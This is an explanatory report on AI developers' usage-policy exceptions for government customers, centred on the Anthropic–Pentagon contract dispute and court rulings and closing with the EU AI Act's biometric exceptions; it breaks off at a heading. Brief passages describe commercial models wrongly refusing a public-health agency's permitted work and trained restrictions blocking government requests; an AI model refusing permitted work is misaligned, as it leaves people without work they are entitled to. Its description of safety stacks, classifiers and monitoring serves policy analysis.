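# Designing exceptions to AI usage policies for government customers

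## What an exception to a usage policy is

A usage policy is the set of rules an AI developer publishes on what people may not do with its models. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, write these rules themselves and bind customers to them through their terms of service. The rules seldom restrict most customers, but they do restrict governments, because they prohibit much of what armies, police forces and intelligence services do, often lawfully, such as designing weapons or tracking people without their consent.

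A state customer is a government body, or a contractor acting for one, that uses a developer's model. When such a customer asks for a prohibited use, the developer can refuse or grant an exception, which permits one named customer to do one described thing that the usage policy prohibits. The difficulty is granting an exception without making the prohibition meaningless.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, prohibits several uses that a government might want. Users may not develop weapons, or write software for targeting or fire control. They may not track a person's movements, biometrics or communications without consent, and Anthropic lists facial recognition, battlefield management and predictive policing as examples. They may not identify material for a government to censor, or have the model suggest whom to investigate, arrest or sentence.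 Anthropic also has abuse by states in mind. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains a new section on deceptive campaigns by citing state media outlets and government propaganda offices that had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

These rules apply to particular uses, and Anthropic says they do not categorically exclude any industry. A defence ministry therefore needs no exception to have Claude summarise procurement regulations.

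It is harder to see how firmly developers enforce such rules. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, catalogued the policies of ten leading developers. All ten published what they permitted, restricted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the policy, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced it. Those counts date from 2023, and some developers have explained more since, but outsiders can still see only part of how a rule is ordinarily enforced when a developer makes an exception to it.

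### Where a limit can sit

A developer can place a limit in the model's training, in the safety stack or in the contract. In training, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests, and the model keeps that behavior wherever it is deployed. The safety stack is the set of technical safeguards around a deployed model, such as classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers) and monitoring for suspicious patterns. Developers often count trained refusals as part of the stack, but the difference matters for exceptions. A developer can adjust a classifier for one customer, while changing what the model has learned generally means supplying that customer with a different model. For example, Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies* reported that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had offered to design custom models for specific national security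 customers.

A contract is a promise about conduct and does not by itself block any use. The developer can respond to a breach by cutting off access or going to court, but only if it learns of the breach.

Technical safeguards sometimes block work that the written policy allows. Anthropic tells users that hitting a block does not in itself mean they have violated the policy. For example, the safeguards against cyberattacks may stop someone from testing the security of their own network, which the policy permits. Anthropic therefore runs a Cyber Verification Program, where such users can apply for adjusted safeguards, and a Life Sciences Verification Program does the same in biology. Both programs adjust the safeguards without changing the policy. An exception changes the policy itself, so unless the developer also adjusts the safeguards, the model could still decline work that an agency has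 signed permission to do.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI contrasted itself with other laboratories, which it said had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI said it would keep control of its own safety stack. (The Department of War is the US Department of Defense, which has used that name since September 2025.) OpenAI was defending a contract it had just signed, and it offered no evidence about its rivals. Even so, if a limit exists only in a usage policy, the developer depends on the customer to follow it.

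### Carve-outs and "any lawful use"

Two other arrangements look like exceptions and work differently.

A standing carve-out is a permanent change to the rules for a whole class of customers or uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), for example, barred all official law-enforcement uses of Claude except back-office work, such as internal training, document summaries and accounting, and the analysis of data to find missing persons. Police forces could rely on these exceptions without asking for permission. The same rule can also be written as a narrower ban with no list of exceptions, which makes the carve-out harder to see. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic replaced the list with plain rules because the exceptions had made it hard to tell which uses it permitted, and said that what it allowed had not changed.

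An "any lawful use" clause is a contract term that lets the government use the model for anything the law allows, even if the usage policy prohibits it. Under OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI also negotiated terms on autonomous weapons and surveillance. How much those terms add is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post that drew on readers' study of national security law, found little tangible evidence of meaningful further restrictions in OpenAI's first statements. Anthropic had objected to the Pentagon's demand for the same phrase, arguing that it would in practice allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

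The three differ in who makes the next decision. When a second agency wants the same thing, a developer that grants exceptions has to assess that agency separately. With a carve-out, the developer has already decided for everyone. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government's own lawyers decide what the law allows.

### What the developers publish

Anthropic was early in putting exceptions for governments into writing. In 2024, when it made two Claude models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service, it announced "a set of contractual exceptions" for carefully selected government agencies. These allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy. The restrictions on disinformation,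 weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. This arrangement was looser than an exception in the strict sense, because "foreign intelligence analysis" is a field of work rather than a specific task, but Anthropic did choose the agencies one by one.

A single sentence in Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to sign contracts with some government bodies to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that the contract's restrictions and the applicable safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms that the policy addresses. This policy sentence is identical in the June 2024 version and the current one, although Anthropic rewrote much of the surrounding text between the two.

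The detail sits on a help page, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*. As the page stood in December 2025, the company weighed five things:

- how suitable its models are for the proposed use
- the agency's legal authorities
- the agency's willingness to stay in dialogue with Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- the degree of independent and democratic oversight of the agency and its use of AI

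The last of these is a striking thing for a supplier to assess, because it requires judging how well a state governs itself. The page also added domestic surveillance to the restrictions that remain. It kept a 2024 limit under which the arrangement applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, on the scale Anthropic uses to match safeguards to how dangerous a model could be. Read literally, that excludes every model Anthropic places at a higher level, and those are the models a government customer is most likely to want.

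Anthropic prohibits particular uses and may relax some of those prohibitions by contract, while OpenAI requires approval for any use in certain fields. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, bar customers from using the services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". In October 2025 the corresponding line covered only national security and intelligence, so law enforcement is a recent addition. On a plain reading, the rule applies even to an intelligence service that wants routine translation, so many approvals under it will not permit anything that the rest of the policy forbids.

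In a separate passage that comes closer to describing true exceptions, OpenAI says it may grant specific partners "case-by-case exceptions" to certain restrictions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the applicable safeguards and the partner's compliance commitments. Each exception covers only the approved partner and use, under the approved conditions. Every customer must still keep human judgement and accountability over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and must respect OpenAI's prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and on evading legal oversight. These are absolute prohibitions, meaning rules to which the developer grants no exceptions, though what they rule out depends a good deal on how OpenAI interprets words such as "mass" and "appropriate".

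OpenAI has used case-by-case review before. The changelog below its policy lists detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and an "App Review" scheme for developers in 2022. In November 2022, the company stopped asking developers to register their applications and switched to automated and manual monitoring. It has since brought back prior approval for the customers whose uses worry it most.

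In national security principles published in July 2026, OpenAI promises a "set process" for applying these limits, with decisions building up into a body of "case law". The comparison with courts is only partly apt because courts publish their judgments. OpenAI commits to sharing its precedents "with the company" and announcing any resulting changes to the principles, so outsiders would see an amended rule but not the case that led to it.

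Google has much less on the subject. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) ends with one sentence allowing exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". It does not mention governments. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which announced the wording, mentions educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. The public-benefit test is broad enough for a ministry to invoke, but nothing suggests that Google wrote it with ministries in mind.

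xAI's sales terms for US federal buyers require them to comply with its acceptable use policy, attach a copy of the policy to the contract, and allow xAI to make only non-material updates to it. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for ordinary business customers let the company update the policy from time to time, without that limit. So a federal agency gets some protection against a sudden tightening of the rules. The rules themselves are broad. xAI's licence for the Grok 2 model lists among them complying with the law, not harming people or property, and respecting guardrails. A soldier and a company lawyer could interpret the rule against harming people or property very differently.

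None of the four developers publishes its criteria for granting exceptions, identifies who decides, or reports how many it has granted, refused or withdrawn. Anthropic and OpenAI list factors, but neither explains how much oversight is enough or which considerations can outweigh others. In an earlier statement on national security, OpenAI promised "a rigorous internal review process" but gave no details. Without figures on exceptions, outsiders cannot tell whether they are rare or a normal part of doing business with a government.

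Contracts are no easier to obtain. When The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for the language of its Pentagon agreement, a spokesperson sent links to public statements by its chief executive, Sam Altman. (The Intercept disclosed in the article that it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024.) There are ordinary reasons for secrecy in parts of this work, where even the customer's name may be sensitive, but they are weaker reasons for withholding a yearly total.

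### When a company licenses a state

Administrators have long granted controlled permission for dangerous things, and export control is the obvious model. A manufacturer that wants to ship a missile component abroad applies to a government office, which can refuse, attach conditions, inspect and ultimately prosecute. The office acts under a statute that the applicant cannot rewrite, and the applicant has little ability to punish the office for refusing.

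In an exception to a usage policy, the company acts as the licensing office and a government is the applicant. Anthropic's clause tailors the restrictions to a customer's "legal authorities", but governments write those authorities and can widen them after the contract is signed. OpenAI tried to address this by tying its Pentagon contract to the surveillance and weapons laws as they stood at signing, a provision that export licensing offices have never needed.

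A developer also has difficulty getting evidence of whether a state customer has kept its word. An export office can demand an exporter's records, but a state customer can classify its own records and decide which of the developer's staff receive clearance to see them. OpenAI accepts in its principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. The developer may then have to rely on the customer's own inspectors.

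A government can retaliate against a developer that refuses it, because it is a regulator as well as a large customer. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a step that OpenAI told the government it opposed. A government can also take its request to another developer, whereas an exporter denied a license by its own government has no other licensing office to try.

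The reversal raises the question of whether a developer has the right, as well as the power, to make these decisions, since its managers, unlike export officials, do not answer to a legislature. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes the company's role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) goes further, stating that the company does not and should not oversee the government. Yet OpenAI reserves the right to review and approve every national security use of its services. These positions are compatible when the company only declines a sale, as any supplier may. They start to conflict when it attaches conditions and wants to check that the customer is keeping them, because checking on a public body looks much like oversight.

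A developer can keep more control over a model that runs on its own servers than an export office can over a machine tool that has left the country. The exporting state can at best send someone to inspect the tool, while the developer can monitor, adjust and switch off the model. OpenAI gave this control as a reason for keeping its Pentagon deployment in the cloud, where it can run and update its own classifiers. The developer's advantage shrinks as the model moves onto machines that the customer controls.

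## What happened when Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated exceptions

Anthropic had little technical control over how the Pentagon used Claude, because the model ran on systems that the Pentagon and its contractors operated. Their dispute over what the usage policy should prohibit was therefore about contract terms. The negotiation began in autumn 2025 and broke down in late February 2026. Within days, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic then sued, so many of the emails and memos behind the dispute are now in court records.

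### A looser policy for defence users

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, which it supplies through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These permissions went well beyond the exceptions for intelligence analysis that Anthropic had announced in 2024. The policy also worked more like a standing exception, since its looser rules covered defence users as a group and the Pentagon did not have to apply for each use.

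Throughout the negotiations, Anthropic kept two prohibitions: the Pentagon could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system identifies a target and launches a strike by itself. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

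In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Government lawyers later cited the episode against Anthropic. Of the events in the court's account, this one comes closest to a developer successfully adapting its restrictions to one agency's work. However, the CDC seems to have needed different safeguards rather than permission for a prohibited use.

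### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the Pentagon, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop the two prohibitions.

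From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended the prohibition on autonomous warfare because Anthropic thought that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the surveillance prohibition because the company thought AI had made possible things that existing law was not written to address.

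Better models and more testing could answer the first objection, so it leaves room for exceptions later. The second applies to the "any lawful use" clause itself, because a promise to obey the law does not reassure someone who thinks the law is out of date. Anthropic also presented both limits as matters of principle, and told the court that giving them up would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch from Claude to another supplier if it wanted to.

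The Pentagon denied that it was trying to do either of the prohibited things. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes an official who told the news site Semafor, "This has nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used." The official added that the Pentagon had to follow US law regardless of Anthropic's policy. If this account is accurate, the disagreement was mainly about whether a supplier should have any say over lawful operations.

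### The missile-defence exchange

In early December 2025, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its prohibition on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei's answer was to check with Anthropic during the attack.

Michael later gave the California court a similar account in a declaration dated 24 March 2026. He wrote that at a contract meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of its red lines. The passage the court quotes does not mention missiles, but Michael was almost certainly describing the same conversation.

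An Anthropic spokesman called the claim that officials would need permission to intercept missiles "patently false", and said every version of the company's proposed contract language would have let Claude support missile defence "and similar uses". Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence. Amodei repeated in February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate such defences.

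The two accounts involve different kinds of permission. A phone call during an attack would be a form of case-by-case review, which is least practical when a hypersonic missile leaves only minutes for a decision. A written term would settle the question in advance.

The written evidence favours Anthropic. The California court had emails between Amodei and Michael from December onwards, and found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The emails do not establish what Amodei said in the meeting. Both accounts could be partly true, since an executive might answer a surprising hypothetical by suggesting a call and later have the case written into the contract. Michael's declaration came after Anthropic had sued, and most of Albergotti's sources were anonymous.

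An offer to relax a prohibition became one of the grounds for treating Anthropic as a threat. In a memo of 2 March on the risk posed by the company, Michael wrote that it had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained in a later declaration that this referred to the exception discussed in December.

Commanders can plan around a flat prohibition because they know in advance what the tool will not be available for. But if exceptions are available on request, a commander may have a working tool and still have to wait for someone at a company to approve its use. In his memo, Michael called this a "significant operational risk".

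"You can't lead tactical ops by exception," the Pentagon official told Albergotti. This objection also applies to exceptions written in advance, because negotiators can only write them for scenarios they have thought of. A term that covers missiles might not cover a swarm of drones attacking a ship. Anthropic's phrase "and similar uses" helps only if the contract also specifies who decides which uses are similar. The Pentagon could stretch the exception a long way if it decides, but if Anthropic decides, someone may still have to call the company.

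The objection is strongest for decisions that people must make in minutes, but much of what a government customer might request takes longer. Building a targeting tool or a surveillance programme usually takes months. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, which would leave time to review a request.

The dispute cannot show whether a formal exception process would have worked, because the two sides never tried one. Neither account of the December meeting mentions a written application, a named person with authority to decide, or a deadline for an answer. Agreeing on permissions before any emergency would have addressed part of Michael's complaint. The Pentagon might have rejected those permissions anyway, since even before the missile question came up, it had demanded that Anthropic remove all restrictions.

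### The January memo and the Maduro raid

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand on Anthropic a general rule. In a memo on AI strategy, he ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services it buys. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". On paper, Pentagon negotiators could no longer agree to a contract with prohibitions and exceptions, but Michael and Amodei kept exchanging drafts.

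A second dispute had begun a few days earlier. On 3 January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a contractor that supplied Claude to the Pentagon, about the model's role in the raid. According to Albergotti, a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern, and Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designations that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

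Michael nevertheless cited the question in the March memo, and the federal appeals court in Washington later gave it weight too. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), the majority wrote that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing operation had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

A developer that grants exceptions will sometimes have to ask how a customer is using its model, if only to check that the customer is meeting the conditions. In this case, the Pentagon heard about the question from another supplier and took it as a warning that Anthropic might interfere.

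### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting to the California court, and the government did not dispute her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he also said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it.

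Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence, and force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as unsafe to buy and the second treated it as essential.

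In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post that also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal determination came on 3 March. Agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off or suspended access to Claude within the week, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

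The two sides were still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Either the remaining gap was narrower than the public statements suggested, or the Pentagon was still using the designation as leverage. The California court found the email hard to reconcile with Michael's memo from two days earlier, which described Anthropic as a hostile company.

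### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, one of which allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore sued in both California and Washington on 9 March. The California judge, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. An appeal reached the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, in early April, according to Anthropic's brief in the Washington case (Anthropic, 2026).

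On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The final rulings came a month apart.

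| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Definition of the risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a covered product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To make an example of a public critic | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
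| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the penalties | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Struck down one designation, and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Left the other designation in force |

Lin called the government's evidence "slim". The whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. By the end of the case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was relying instead on its lack of trust in the company. Lin also found nothing in the record about what less intrusive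 measures the Pentagon had considered.

The ruling did not require the Pentagon to do business with Anthropic. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". On this view, a government may stop buying from a developer that refuses to lift a prohibition, but it may not punish the developer for criticising it.

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in Washington, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the broader statute does not require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post on the ruling. The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered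 that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use models "that remain trapped in amber".

The concern about new versions is reasonable, because a developer could train the next model to refuse more, but it is a weaker argument for making Anthropic accept the clause. Lin found that the usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual, so deleting the two prohibitions would not have changed what Claude would do. Even if Anthropic had signed, the Pentagon would still have depended on a model the company had trained. The majority could answer that a company's refusal to sign is some evidence of how it might train the next version. The two courts differ most on this judgement about trust.

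The majority's treatment of alternatives matters more for exceptions. Before excluding a supplier, the Pentagon must determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". For instance, it could have kept Claude out of weapons systems but continued using it for paperwork. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. A case-by-case exception process consists of such inquiries, so under this ruling the Pentagon can decline the process and exclude the developer instead.

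The courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same few weeks of events. The D.C. majority relied on timing, in reasoning that Eugene Volokh excerpts at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon awarded Anthropic contracts even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only after the company refused the clause.

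Lin relied on what officials had written. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had risen, and Hegseth's post accused the company of arrogance. The timeline is good evidence that advocacy alone did not cause the exclusion, but it does not explain why a memo on supply-chain security discussed press coverage.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The rulings' interpretations of the two laws can therefore both stand, even though the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon acted.

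Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so requires deliberate subversion and deceit. She wrote that Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Because she found that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, she did not address the free-speech claim.

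Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Henderson's reading fits the purpose of a supply-chain law better, since a restriction announced openly would be largely ineffective as sabotage. The phrase "any person" still supports the majority, because it is plainly wider than "adversary" in the older statute.

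### The rivals and the appeal

The Pentagon had other suppliers by the time Hegseth set the deadline. An official told Albergotti on 24 February that xAI was already on board and that other leading developers were close to agreements for classified work. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted "all lawful purposes" along with the additional terms whose value is disputed. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". Under the January memo, any developer that sells AI services to the Pentagon can expect the lawful-purposes clause in its contract.

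Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

A government that can turn to another developer has less reason to accept conditions, unless the first developer has a better model. Anthropic had some of that advantage. In February, Claude was one of the few models available for classified work. After the designations, the government kept talking to the company about Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on it, and the California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

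Anthropic says the Pentagon's March designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Other developers now have to weigh that risk when deciding whether to refuse a government's request.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

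The case was still open in mid-November, with no settlement. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Under Lin's order, other agencies can use Claude, and military contractors can do unrelated business with Anthropic.

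## Deciding which prohibitions can have exceptions

During its negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. It was in effect deciding which prohibitions were negotiable while a large customer pressed it to drop them all. A developer can make these decisions before anyone applies for an exception by sorting its prohibitions into three groups. Prohibitions in the first group are absolute and have no exceptions. Those in the second stay in force, but the developer will consider requests for exceptions one at a time. Those in the third are too broad, and the developer should write standing exceptions to them so that it does not keep reviewing the same harmless request.

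### Five tests

The most important factors are how severe the harm would be and whether it can be undone. In an invented example, 100 agencies ask for the same prohibited use. Ninety-five would use it properly, each producing one unit of benefit, and five would abuse it. A review panel catches four of the five abusers but wrongly refuses ten honest applicants. If each abuse does 10 units of harm, the panel's decisions produce a net benefit of 75 units, compared with zero under a flat ban. If each abuse does 100 units of harm, they produce a net loss of 15. Even a fairly good panel can therefore be worse than a ban when a single mistake is bad enough. Anthropic's rule against modifying pathogens to make them more transmissible or more resistant to treatment is the obvious candidate for an absolute prohibition, because withdrawing an exception would not bring back a pathogen that had already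 been released.

The next test is whether the developer, or someone it trusts, could detect misuse. This can be hard even when the developer can see all usage. Anthropic shut down the accounts of researchers who were using Claude to study features of the chikungunya virus such as transmissibility and immune evasion, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The company could not tell whether the researchers meant well, and it acted partly because they had tried to hide their work. Anthropic sees far less on government networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but that Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. An exception on such a network fails this test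 unless someone inside the government watches for misuse and reports it.

Reliability is a separate matter, because even a well-vetted, well-meaning customer can do harm with a model that makes mistakes. In its evidence to the California court, Anthropic described its usage policy as covering "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Amodei also warned that using Claude for domestic surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". When a prohibition is based on reliability, the developer should specify which test results would end it, and limit any exceptions to trials until the model achieves them.

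The developer should also ask whether requests will recur. If later applications will look like the first, the developer is setting a general rule and should publish it. The back-office carve-out for police was a rule of this kind, and Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) extended it to more countries, with call centre support as one of the permitted tasks. Reviewing every police call centre separately would have taken a lot of work, protected hardly anyone, and got reviewers into the habit of approving whatever came in.

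The last test is whether the rule protects people from the customer itself. A ban on writing malicious software mainly guards against criminals, so the risk is lower when the customer is a government cybersecurity agency. Bans on censorship and on tracking people without consent exist largely to protect people from governments. For these bans, the customer's government status is no reassurance, and its legal authority is weak evidence that a use is acceptable, since the customer may have written the law. The developer should either make such a rule absolute or allow exceptions only with approval from a body that the customer does not control.

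The tests give fairly clear results at the extremes of Anthropic's published rules. The bans on designing biological weapons and on picking out content for a government to censor should be absolute, the first because the potential harm is too severe and the second because the people at risk are the customer's own citizens. Breaking into a ransomware gang's servers without permission is a better candidate for an exception, because the target is specific and a panel can examine the plan. Tracking a named person without consent is harder to decide. The harm is serious and the customer is the main danger, but a flat ban would wrongly block a search for a kidnapped child.

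### A refusal that needed no exception

Some requests only look like requests for an exception. In 2025, for example, the CDC, the US public health agency, met refusals while using a commercial model with safeguards that can intervene during a conversation. Anthropic helped arrange access "appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise", according to the California court.

The agency first had to determine whether its work broke the usage policy. A disease-control agency has to ask about pathogens, and Anthropic's policy does not prohibit ordinary public health work. If the work was permitted, the agency needed different settings rather than an exception. Sending the case to a review panel would have delayed legitimate work and recorded an exception for something the policy already allowed.

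A developer should therefore check the configuration before opening an application. This also protects the developer, because every misplaced refusal gives the government an argument against restrictions in general, as the CDC's trouble did in the Pentagon case.

### How the EU prohibits a use and then permits it

The European Union has already tried to write exceptions to a prohibition on a government use of AI. Article 5 of its main AI law, the AI Act, bans real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, among other practices. This usually means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing face-recognition cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people.

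The European Parliament had wanted a total ban, while several member states wanted more freedom for their police, as Magenta (2026), in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*, recounts. The compromise keeps the ban as the general rule, in force since February 2025, and allows three purposes:

- searching for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
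- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder and human trafficking, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even for a permitted purpose, the police must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database before using it. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, they must then send a reasoned request for each use to a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision is binding.

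In an urgent case the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. Police can also delay registration in an emergency, but the Act makes no similar allowance for the impact assessment, so they need to complete it before they start.

The police must notify both the data protection authority and the AI market regulator of each use. These regulators report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes combined figures. The public sees little else, because police systems are registered in a part of the database closed to the public.

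The Act addresses the last of the five tests by not letting the police, whom the ban is meant to restrain, approve their own exceptions. It also makes part of the harm reversible by requiring deletion. An AI developer could copy both features, but it cannot create an independent court where a country has none.

Under the Act, police may use the technology only if their member state has first passed a law authorising it. Each state may also set stricter limits or allow no exceptions. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from a network of digital rights groups, points out that the practice stays banned in any country that has not legislated. A government that wants an exception therefore has to argue for it in public.

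### Italy's version

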